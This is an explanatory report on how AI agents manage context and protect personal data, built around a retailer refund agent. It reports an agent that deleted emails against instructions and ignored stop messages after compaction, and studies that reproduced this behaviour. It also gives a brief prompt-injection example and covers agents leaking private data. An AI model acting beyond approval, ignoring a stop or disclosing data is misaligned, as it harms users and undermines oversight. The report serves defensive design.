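According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), coding agents use about 3,500 times as many tokens on a task as a model uses to answer a single question about code. Most of the cost comes from input, because the harness normally resends the whole context at every step. If the agent opens a file in step 2, the model receives it again in every later step.

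Suppose the fixed text (the system prompt and tool descriptions) is S tokens long, and each step adds a tokens of requests and results. The model receives S tokens at the first step, S + a at the second, S + 2a at the third, and so on. Over n steps:

total input = nS + a × n(n − 1)/2

With S = 20,000 and a = 2,000, a 20-step task uses 400,000 + 380,000 = 780,000 input tokens, although the context never exceeds 58,000. If the developer cuts S to 5,000 and a to 500, the total falls to 195,000.

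The second part of the formula grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the original agent takes 40 steps instead of 20, it uses 2,360,000 tokens, about three times as many. A wasted step also uses more tokens late in a task, since the agent sends 58,000 tokens at step 20 and only 20,000 at step 1.

### Caching lowers the price of repeated text

With prompt caching, the provider stores its work on the beginning of the context and reuses it as long as that beginning stays the same. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) assumes that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. In the 20-step example, the model receives 58,000 new tokens and 722,000 repeated ones. If storing the text costs nothing extra, the bill is the same as for about 130,000 uncached tokens.

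The model still receives all 780,000 tokens, so caching doesn't reduce the amount of customer data it receives or stop irrelevant text from distracting it.

Caching also means that cutting text can raise the bill. Suppose the context has reached 58,000 tokens, of which only the latest 2,000 are new. Sending it costs the same as 7,600 ordinary tokens. If the harness first deletes 10,000 tokens of old results from just after the fixed text, the provider has to process everything after the cut again at full price, and the shorter context costs the same as 30,000 ordinary tokens. Each later step saves the equivalent of 1,000 ordinary tokens, so the cut pays for itself only after about 23 more steps.

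The agent may also need what the harness removed. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps to work out what was missing and read it again.

### Loading tool descriptions on demand

Tool descriptions often make up much of the fixed text. In one example from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, an agent connects to five services, including GitHub and Slack, whose 58 tools take about 55,000 tokens to describe.

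Anthropic's solution is to start the agent with a search tool, which uses about 500 tokens. When the agent needs to use GitHub, it searches for "github", and the search adds the matching tool descriptions to its context. In an example with more than 50 tools, this reduces the starting context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

These examples only illustrate the saving, but Anthropic also tested accuracy on tasks with large tool libraries. With tool search, Claude Opus 4 improved from 49% to 74%, and the newer Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. The smaller gain for Opus 4.5 suggests that better models have less trouble choosing from a long list of tools. The post doesn't give token counts for these tests, and Anthropic was promoting its own product.

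Searching for tools adds a delay, so Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded. It expects less benefit for agents with fewer than ten tools, so the refund agent, which has four, has little to gain.

An agent with more tools may never search for the one it needs. In an example from *SING* (2026), an agent was asked for the phase of the moon on the month and day the author of *The Haunting of Hill House* died, but in the year the book came out. It searched for moon-phase tools and a general Wikipedia search tool, but never for one that could look up the author's death. Similarly, a large retailer's agent could refund a faulty kettle without searching for the tool that lists dangerous products.

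*Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) describes an agent that can search for another tool when a call fails because an input is missing. That would help with the moon question, where the agent needs a date to continue, but not with the kettle, because the refund works without the safety check.

### Returning only the needed data

The model receives a tool result again at every later step, so returning only the needed fields saves tokens each time. Suppose `get_order` returns a 2,000-token record and the refund agent needs only 200 tokens of it. During the kettle refund, the model receives the record three times: before it requests the payment, before it writes the reply and before it closes the case. Leaving out the other fields saves 1,800 tokens each time, or 5,400 in total.

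Whoever chooses the fields has to predict what the agent will need. If the shorter record leaves out the delivery date, the model can't tell whether the customer is within the 30-day limit, and it may guess. The record should therefore at least list the fields it omits.

An agent can also write a short program that calls the tools, processes the data and returns only the result to the model. In one of Anthropic's examples, a manager asks which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budgets. Ordinary tool calls would put more than 2,000 expense items into the context for the model to add up, whereas a program can do the sums and return only two or three names.

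The largest reported reduction for this method, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000 (98.7%), comes from a 2025 Anthropic post about using code with the Model Context Protocol. The example is an agent that copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive to a sales database. It is an illustration and includes no success rate.

Anthropic later reported a much smaller reduction in token use from internal tests on complex research tasks. Average use fell 37%, from 43,588 tokens to 27,297. Accuracy rose slightly, from 25.6% to 28.5% on one set of tasks and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another.

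The research firm AIMultiple tested the method independently with GPT-4.1. Code reduced input from 771,000 tokens to 165,000 and cut the estimated cost by about 70%, although the model wrote more than twice as much output. Both methods succeeded on every query, so the queries were too easy to show whether code makes an agent more or less reliable. GPT-4.1 is also now an old model.

Anthropic warns that running code written by a model requires a sandbox, limits on computing resources and monitoring, which bring security concerns that direct tool calls avoid. The harness must also check each tool call the code makes. Otherwise, a faulty loop could issue a hundred wrong refunds before the model receives any result. In Anthropic's system, the code pauses at every tool call until the developer's software returns a result, so the usual checks can still run there.

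The model may also miss something it would have noticed in the full data. The program that adds up travel expenses won't show that an employee claimed the same hotel bill twice unless the model also checks for duplicates.

### Shortening the history

Harnesses usually shorten a long history by summarising it (compaction). Satish and colleagues cite a study of 13 million sessions with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The sessions that needed compaction accounted for 44.2% of all tokens, and the median compaction removed 72.8% of the context.

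A harness can also delete the oldest messages, or replace only old tool results with a note that it has cleared them. Satish and colleagues compared these methods in nearly 35,000 runs with three small open models. The percentages below are the shares of 100 real software faults from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified that the models solved. The number after each percentage is the estimated input cost relative to keeping the full history.

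| Method | Qwen | Devstral | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the full history | 53.0%, 1.00 | 55.7%, 1.00 | 41.0%, 1.00 |
| Delete the oldest messages | 44.3%, 0.87 | 55.7%, 0.89 | 38.3%, 0.78 |
| Clear old tool results when the context gets long | 53.7%, 0.71 | 53.0%, 0.88 | 38.7%, 0.70 |
| Clear old tool results after every step | 51.3%, 0.95 | 38.7%, 0.91 | 41.3%, 0.78 |
| Summarise the whole history | 42.0%, 0.93 | 52.7%, 0.85 | 28.3%, 0.64 |

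Token counts alone would have been misleading. With Qwen, clearing old results saved 43% of tokens and summarising everything saved 41%. But clearing results cut the cost by 29% without reducing the success rate, while summarising cut the cost by only 7% and lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points.

On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, most methods cut Qwen's token use to between a quarter and two-fifths of the original amount. Eleven of the twelve methods lowered its success rate by 5 to 13 points, and every method made the runs slower. The researchers suspect that an agent fixing software can recover lost facts by rereading the code, while other command-line work may depend on results that the harness has removed.

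A nearly unchanged total can also hide losses on individual tasks. When the harness combined clearing with summarising, Qwen solved 52 software tasks, compared with 53 with the full history. It solved seven tasks that it had failed with the full history, but failed eight that it had previously solved. A company that checked only the total might not notice that its agent could no longer do a job it used to do well.

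The best method differed between the three models, so a company can't use these results to choose a method for a leading commercial model. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a new way for Codex to preserve and retrieve context once the available space is full. Earlier models relied on summaries.

### Separate contexts and budgets

A main agent can split a long job into subtasks and give each one its own context. If it divides the 20-step task into four subtasks of five steps, each uses 120,000 tokens, for a total of 480,000 instead of 780,000, before counting the main agent's own calls. This saves tokens because the results of one subtask aren't sent to the others. But each subtask depends on what the main agent passes on. If the user said not to contact a certain supplier and the main agent leaves that out, the agent writing the emails won't have that instruction.

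An organisation can also limit waste by capping the tokens or steps in a run. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites research showing that failed attempts use more tokens than successful ones. The extra tokens go to reopening the same files, repeating failed actions and continuing after the problem is solved.

A token cap is hard to set well because *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that token use varies widely even when an agent repeats the same task. A cap near the average would end many runs that would otherwise succeed.

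Agents also tend to stop too early even without a token limit. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of agents on real tools, early stopping accounted for 41.4% of GPT-5.4's diagnosed failures and 36.3% of Claude Opus 4.6's. An agent rushing to stay within a tight token limit might check even less before acting.

A cap can also end a run halfway through a task, for example after the refund but before the reply. The harness should then pass the case to a person, with a record of what the agent has done. The kettle refund needs five calls to the model, so the retailer could hand over any case that reaches 15.

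### Do long contexts still make models less accurate?

The best-known evidence that long contexts are a problem is Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. Chroma sells software that finds relevant text for models, so it benefits if people believe this. But its tests were well designed, because they kept the question the same and varied only the amount of surrounding text.

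In one test by Chroma, a long collection of essays contained a sentence about the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate. Models became less reliable at finding it as the text got longer. They also did worse when Chroma added a similar sentence about advice from a professor, and worse again with four similar sentences. Agents face the same problem because business records contain many near-matches, such as when a customer may have bought two kettles and the agent has to refund the right one.

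Many models from early 2026 still had this problem, but to very different degrees. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to one million tokens. The average overall score was 24.3% lower when the tests went up to a million tokens than when they stopped at 128,000. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 8.5%, while that of a version of GLM-4.7 fell by 60.5%. Part of the drop occurred because some models couldn't accept a million tokens, so the researchers cut out the middle of the text for them.

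Scores also depended on the type of task. GPT-5.2's score for finding specific passages fell from 88 to 47 over the longer range, but it still scored 98 on learning from examples in the text.

GPT-6 Astra does much better at finding passages. Willison reports that the model scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 96.3% between 512,000 and one million on OpenAI's own test, which hides eight similar items in a long text. For the strongest models, poor performance on such simple searches may no longer be a reason to shorten the context.

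*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that scores fell sharply as questions about long texts became harder, for models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Those models predate GPT-6 Astra, so the result may not apply to it. A company can test this on its own agent by running the same real cases with the full context and with a shorter one.

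### When a summary drops an instruction

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that once a harness replaces the history with a summary, the model no longer receives anything missing from the summary. Summer Yue says this is how her OpenClaw agent lost the instruction to wait for her approval before deleting emails.

New instructions didn't stop the agent either. A screenshot on Willison's blog (2026) shows her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and "Stop don't do anything" a minute later, while the agent kept running commands to delete old mail. The agent later told her, Windows Central reports, that it had saved her requirement to its memory as a hard rule, but that rule is only text, like her original instruction.

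In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation to find out how often this happens. They asked an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." When the context reached 100,000 tokens, the harness summarised it. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions.

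In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before the summary, but it did in 30 of them afterwards. Only 25 of the summaries kept the instruction, and one summary changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was lost (37%), and in two of the 25 where it was kept.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found nearly the same rate in a test of seven models, which broke a rule 38% of the time when the summary dropped it and never when the summary kept it. Summaries were much more likely to drop an organisation's own policies than general safety rules. This is a particular problem for retailers, whose refund limits are this kind of policy.

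Summaries lose these instructions because they are written to help the agent continue its task. They focus on the goal, the progress so far and the next steps, and an instruction to wait can look like a minor detail.

Users can help a little by stressing an instruction. In one of the tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, calling an instruction important raised the share that survived summarising from 24.4% to 38.3%. Summarising sooner also helped. In one set of conversations, about 90% survived when the context was only 10,000 tokens long. But frequent summaries create more chances to lose something and can also hurt the agent's work. When Satish and colleagues raised the threshold for summarising from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, Qwen's success on 25 software tasks rose from 50.7% to 62.7%.

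A better solution is to keep the instructions separate from the summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any lasting restrictions to a separate list and add that list after every summary. More than 90% of restrictions survived. On two-choice questions about what to do next, models then followed the restriction at least 93% of the time, compared with about 54% when they had only the summary.

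Chen's version of this adds only about 47 tokens to the context, which comes to 940 over 20 steps, in a task that uses 780,000. Saving those tokens would not be worth the risk when the agent can delete someone's email.

Even when Wang, Zhang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the first message after the summary, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, so software limits are still needed. The harness should also keep its full log of tool calls when it shortens the model's context, so that approvals and monitoring still work.

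### Few tokens don't mean narrow access

An agent that uses tool search may start with 8,700 tokens and still be able to call every tool in a large library. Unlike the filtering in Uppala's experiment, tool search leaves forbidden tools available to any agent that searches for them. If hidden text in an email leads the model to search for "delete customer", the model may well find a tool that does this.

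When an agent can run code, the token count is an even less informative measure of how much data it handles. A program can read 10,000 customer records and return five to the model. It could also send all 10,000 to an attacker's server without adding any of them to the model's context.

An agent that reads a 50,000-token manual but can't change anything is much less dangerous than one with a 3,000-token context that can pay any amount to any card. To find out how much an agent can do, the retailer has to check what its tools and credentials permit, including the tools it hasn't loaded yet.

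## How is personal data kept from the model?

A short order record saves tokens but may still include the customer's home address. The retailer can leave the address out, replace it with a placeholder, or use software to remove it from text the customer wrote. To choose between these, the retailer has to know what the agent needs, which data protection law already requires it to work out.

### What counts as "necessary"?

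Under Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the organisation's purpose in using it. Under Article 25, organisations must design their systems around this principle and, by default, use only the data that each specific purpose requires. This limit applies to how much data they collect, what they do with it, how long they keep it and who can see it.

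The refund agent has a narrow purpose, so the retailer can list the data it needs. This is much harder for an office assistant asked to "help with my work", because almost any email could be useful, and the agent often can't tell until it has read it. According to *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note by France's AI and digital council (CIANum), agents may draw on emails, browsing history and files to anticipate what a user wants, and it isn't always easy to show that they need all of this data.

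An organisation might try to avoid the problem by declaring a very broad purpose. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office lists this among the new risks of agents in its *Tech futures* report. The report's chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* tells organisations not to give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future".

*Agentic artificial intelligence*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), applies data minimisation to each operation as well as to the whole task. An agent doesn't need the recipient's name to check an email's grammar. It needs the name to send the email, but then has no reason to analyse the text. This approach helps even with an open-ended assistant. Nobody can list everything the assistant will need this month, but a developer can usually say what a single operation needs.

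### Advice from the UK, Spain and France

The three documents appeared in January, February and July 2026. They interpret existing law and don't create new duties. The ICO describes its report as "early thoughts", and the law firm A&O Shearman notes in *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* that the ICO's report is not formal guidance.

| Topic | ICO, UK | AEPD, Spain | CIANum, France |
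|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Set a specific purpose for each stage of processing | Minimise data for the whole process and for each operation | Use data only for the tasks the agent was given |
| Sources | Select tools and databases carefully; the agent can ask before opening personal data | The organisation limits each process to the sources it needs | The user chooses which data the agent can reach |
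| Filtering | Masking can support other controls | Check data moving between the agent's steps and to outside parties | Filter every request to a model, mainly to stop misuse |
| Memory | Wrong entries can affect many later decisions | Separate it by process, case or user | Give each agent its own memory, and separate it by purpose |
| Retention | Comply with the general limits on storage | Set a period for each category of data | Make entries expire, or limit the memory's size |

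The Spanish and French papers differ most on who should choose the sources. Letting the user choose suits a personal assistant, but their mailbox also contains messages from friends and colleagues, who have no say. The refund agent's customers never see its settings, so the retailer has to choose for them.

The people the ICO consulted also disagreed about how soon an agent should get more data. Some wanted users to extend its access gradually, once it had proved reliable. Others preferred to give it a lot of context at the start, to help it learn and personalise its work. The gradual approach fits the law better, since an organisation can show which task made each increase in access necessary.

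### The refund, field by field

Most of a customer's record has no bearing on whether her kettle arrived cracked.

| Data | Does the model need it? | Which tool needs it? |
|---|---|---|
| Item and price paid | Yes | `issue_refund`, to check the amount |
| Order and delivery dates | Yes, or only "delivered 6 days ago" | None |
| Reason for the complaint | Yes | None |
| Payment card | No | `issue_refund` |
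| Email address | No | `send_reply` |
| Name | Only a placeholder | `send_reply` |
| Home address, phone number, date of birth | No | None |

In the refund policy described earlier, the model supplied the card, order number and amount. The retailer could change `issue_refund` so that the payment service looks up the original card itself. The model then couldn't reveal the card number in a reply.

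The software can sometimes give the model the answer to a question instead of the underlying data. If the only question is whether the customer is within the 30-day limit, `get_order` can return "yes" or "no" instead of the date.

The fields needed depend on the request. If the customer wants a replacement kettle, the delivery service needs her home address, but the model still doesn't. The retailer can leave fields out reliably only if it knows what its records contain, so the AEPD recommends a catalogue that labels each dataset or field. Field selection can't remove personal details from the customer's own email, which the model has to read to understand the complaint.

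### How a placeholder works

Suppose Ana Ruiz writes: "The kettle in order 1042 arrived cracked. Please reply to ana@example.com. Ana Ruiz."

1. The harness finds her name and email address. It replaces them with CUSTOMER_1 and EMAIL_1, and stores the real values in a table that the model can't read.
2. The model receives: "The kettle in order 1042 arrived cracked. Please reply to EMAIL_1. CUSTOMER_1."
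3. After the refund, the model calls `send_reply` with EMAIL_1 as the recipient and a message that begins "Dear CUSTOMER_1".
4. Software inside the tool checks that EMAIL_1 stands for the address on the order. It then restores both values and sends the email to Ana.
5. The tool returns "sent to EMAIL_1" to the model.

The last step is easy to get wrong. If the tool returned a copy of the finished email, Ana's name and address would enter the model's context.

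The harness should use the same placeholder for Ana throughout the case, or the model may treat her as two people. The harness should use a new placeholder in her next case, so that a company running the model can't link her complaints through it. The AEPD similarly suggests using one-time identifiers when an agent's components exchange data about a user.

A placeholder hides facts about a value that the model may need. For example, if delivery to Alaska costs more, a model that sees only ADDRESS_1 can't explain the extra charge. The harness could give it "address in Alaska" instead, which reveals more than the placeholder but much less than the full address.

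### Why the data are not anonymous

Replacing names in this way is pseudonymisation, the GDPR's term for processing data so that nobody can link it to a person without additional information. Here that information is the table, which the retailer must keep separately and protect. Because the retailer can restore Ana's name, the messages it holds are still personal data, and she keeps her rights over them.

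Deleting the table wouldn't make the messages anonymous either, because anyone with access to the shop's systems could look up order 1042. Data are anonymous only if nobody has a reasonably likely way to identify the person.

Free text can also identify someone without a name or number. "I'm the head teacher at the village school, and the kettle cracked at our centenary party" could point to one person. Even when the recipient already knows a person's name, a detail can reveal something private about them. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the weather near his oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering. The hospital's name suggests that he has cancer, even though it doesn't look like personal data.

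Software also misses details that are more obvious, such as email addresses and phone numbers. Li and Xu's basic detector found only 43.5% of these direct identifiers. Adding a language-processing tool raised this to 73.9% and took another 26 milliseconds. The retailer already holds Ana's name, address and phone number, so it can search her email for those exact values before it looks for unfamiliar ones.

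### How much can an organisation remove?

In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) tried to measure the least personal data a model needs. They treated this as an optimisation problem:

maximise the privacy of the edited message, provided that usefulness of the answer ≥ a set minimum

One study used 315 real chatbot requests and 218 medical and legal exam questions, all containing personal details. Software could keep each detail, make it more general or remove it. It started with the most heavily edited version of a message and restored details step by step until the answer was good enough. For the chatbot requests, the software put the real details back into the answer, and GPT-4o judged whether the result was as good as the answer to the original message.

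| Model, on chatbot requests | Removed | Made more general | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

Stronger models generally needed fewer personal details. This helps privacy because organisations usually use the strongest models through another company's servers, while a very small model can run on the user's own device.

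The method measures how much personal data can be withheld, but it doesn't protect anyone. The researchers judged each edited request by comparing its answer with the model's answer to the original, so the model had already received everything. A usable filter has to predict which details the model will need, and Zhou and colleagues found that models were bad at this. When a model chose the edits in one attempt, it usually revealed more than the search had shown to be necessary. Models also tended to generalise details they could have removed. The tests covered only single answers, whereas an agent may need a detail ten steps later.

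Removed details were hard to recover. Two other models, guessing from the edited text, recovered between 2.7% and 7.7% of them, depending on the dataset, and 5.6–14.9% of the details that had been made more general. The models had only the message to work from, so someone with outside knowledge, such as familiarity with the village school, could recover more.

### Filters that run before the agent

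A local filter removes personal data before the text leaves the organisation's or user's own computers. Zhou and colleagues cite PAPILLON, which combines a local model with a more powerful one on the internet and is meant to balance privacy against usefulness. *GapLeak* (2026) describes AirGapAgent, an earlier two-model design in which a filter passes on only the user data the current task requires.

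Such filters have to judge what is necessary before the agent starts. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova et al., 2025), an early test, found it ineffective to have GPT-4o strip unneeded data from users' documents before the agent saw them. Newer models may do better. For structured records, though, a list of permitted fields is easier to check than a model's judgment, so filters are best kept for emails and other free text.

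### Data that the agent passes on

A model may need personal data that an outside tool does not. Most privacy tests of agents give the model such data and check what it sends to websites and tools.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues built 246 tasks on copies of Reddit, a shopping site and the programming site GitLab. In one task, the agent had to comment on a code change using information from a chat between colleagues. The chat also mentioned that one of them would soon be away, and the agent included this in its public comment. GPT-4o disclosed irrelevant private data in 36.2% of tasks. A prompt that explained what to leave out, with worked examples, reduced this to 8.5%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 45.5% to 41.5%.

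Leaks were most common when agents wrote long texts. At least one model leaked something in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. The refund agent's replies therefore deserve more attention than its order searches.

These models date from 2024. Li and Xu tested three models from the same year on 20 everyday requests. Between 81% and 88% of the tool calls contained unneeded private data. Privacy instructions reduced this share to 36% for GPT-4o but only to 76% for Llama 3.3. When a user wanted to ask his manager for a day off, all three models mentioned his panic attacks in the email.

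Li and Xu's solution is software that rewrites the arguments before the tool receives them. It scores each call as:

privacy cost = sum of (sensitivity × exposure × necessity) over every private detail found

Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure depends on how far the organisation can trust the tool's operator, and reaches 1 for an outside company with no data protection agreement. The necessity term is 0 if the tool needs the detail and 1 if it doesn't. For the weather request, the hospital's name scores 4, and its street address and postcode score 3 each, a total of 10. The software sends only "New York, NY", which scores 0.

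In tests on 307 tool calls, this rewriting reduced the score by 81–92%, and the tools still received valid arguments. The score counts only the details that the software detects, so a low score doesn't prove that a call is safe.

*ArguShield*, by Fu and Fu (2026), tested four newer models, all from 2026, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, on 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. Its software checks where each value in a tool call came from, whether the task needs it and whether this recipient should have it. It then sends the value, withholds it or asks the user. The disclosure rates below count values that the agent sent without asking when it should have asked or withheld them. All figures are averages across the four models.

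| Protection | Disclosure, standard tasks | Tasks completed | Disclosure, high-risk tasks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 97% | 76% | 97% |
| Privacy instruction | 4% | 75% | 4% | 69% |
| Value-by-value checks | 9% | 97% | 6% | 97% |

Newer models still disclosed far too much by default. The privacy instruction stopped slightly more disclosures than the checks did, but it caused many tasks to fail. An instruction also leaves the agent with access to all the data. *GapLeak* found that instructions to use only necessary data were only partly effective against attacks by manipulated websites.

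With checks, the agents completed 97% of tasks when a simulated user said yes to every question, but no real users took part. When the simulated user said no to every question, the agents still completed about 93%, so most tasks didn't depend on the doubtful values. But the software asked about roughly one value in five, and real people might soon say yes by habit.

Fu and Fu also ran their checks on 123 of the AgentDAM tasks. The disclosure rate fell from 74.6% to 12.8%, and the share of completed tasks fell from 96.7% to 93.5%. The checks don't cover an agent's final answers or anything it writes to a shared memory.

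### What an agent remembers

The context disappears when a task ends, but many agents have a memory that lasts from one task to the next. Memory spares customers from repeating themselves, but it also lets data given for one purpose be used for another. For example, Ana may tell a retailer's refund agent that she is returning a kettle late because she was in hospital. The refund agent has a reason to use that fact, but if the fact goes into a shared memory, the retailer's marketing agent may use it to choose her adverts.

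Keeping a separate memory for each purpose prevents this, but it can hide useful patterns. An agent whose memory covers only the current case won't detect a customer's fifth refund in a month. The retailer can have ordinary software count the refunds and send the model only a flag that the case needs a review.

Errors also last longer in memory. The ICO warns that a false detail, whether the agent read it or made it up, can affect many decisions. If several agents have their own memories, correcting one may leave the error in the others. In CIANum's example, a user deletes a sensitive file from a folder he shares with an agent but can't easily tell whether the agent's memory still holds its contents. Deleting memories automatically after a set time limits how long such data remains, but it also removes things the user wanted the agent to keep.

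The AEPD suggests letting users turn memory off, and notes that this is different from telling the model to ignore what it has stored. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has a criterion on memory that Australian agencies "should" meet. It covers what AI agents may store, for how long, how to purge it and which entry to trust when two conflict. Under the same criterion, agencies should capture everything they need for their records, including agents' prompts, inputs and outputs. An agency could therefore delete a fact from an agent's memory and still have to keep it in a log.

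### Logs that keep what minimisation removes

Investigating why an agent paid the wrong person requires a detailed record. CIANum aims to let users see, for every task, which data the system used, which agents and outside services took part, and in what order. But a log that stores every prompt in full also stores any customer data in those prompts, often with less protection than the customer database has.

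The retailer can keep two logs. The main one records each tool call, the rule that allowed it, the amount and the time, with placeholders for people. A separate log holds the full messages, and only a few investigators can open it. The retailer deletes those messages after, say, 30 days, unless someone has complained about the case.

The AEPD adds that a component serving several purposes, such as the language model, should record where requests come from and what type they are, but not their content. Each process then keeps its own log under its own rules. If an outside company runs the model, the retailer has to put this requirement in the contract, and may be unable to check that the company complies.

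With a short retention period, if a customer disputes a refund after three months, the messages that would have settled the matter are gone. The retailer should therefore base the period on how long complaints usually take to arrive. The main log is still personal data, because its order numbers can be linked to customers.

A model may repeat private details when it explains its reasoning. Where this is a risk, the Digital Transformation Agency suggests that agencies use an auditable record of the decision instead of the reasoning.

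### When reviewers and models need more

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers caught far more bad actions when they saw the full details and the earlier steps. A reviewer who sees only placeholders such as CUSTOMER_1 and EMAIL_1 can't tell that a reply is going to the wrong person. The harness can show her the real values while the model continues to work with the placeholders. More employees then see personal data, so each reviewer should have access only to the case she is reviewing.

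The model can also decide wrongly because the harness removed too much data. If a filter deletes Ana's hospital stay as sensitive health data, the agent may refuse her late return, even though the shop makes exceptions for illness. The GDPR doesn't require this deletion, because data must be "adequate" as well as limited. Of the mistakes that remained in Fu and Fu's test, 43% involved withholding too much, 18% involved releasing too much, and the rest were needless questions.

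The retailer can look for these errors with the same comparison it uses to test a shortened context, and have an employee examine every case where the decisions differ. Because this comparison uses the full data, the retailer should run it on a small sample in a restricted system. In live cases, the agent should be able to report that a fact is missing. Software can then give the agent only that field if the retailer's rules allow it, or pass the case to a person.
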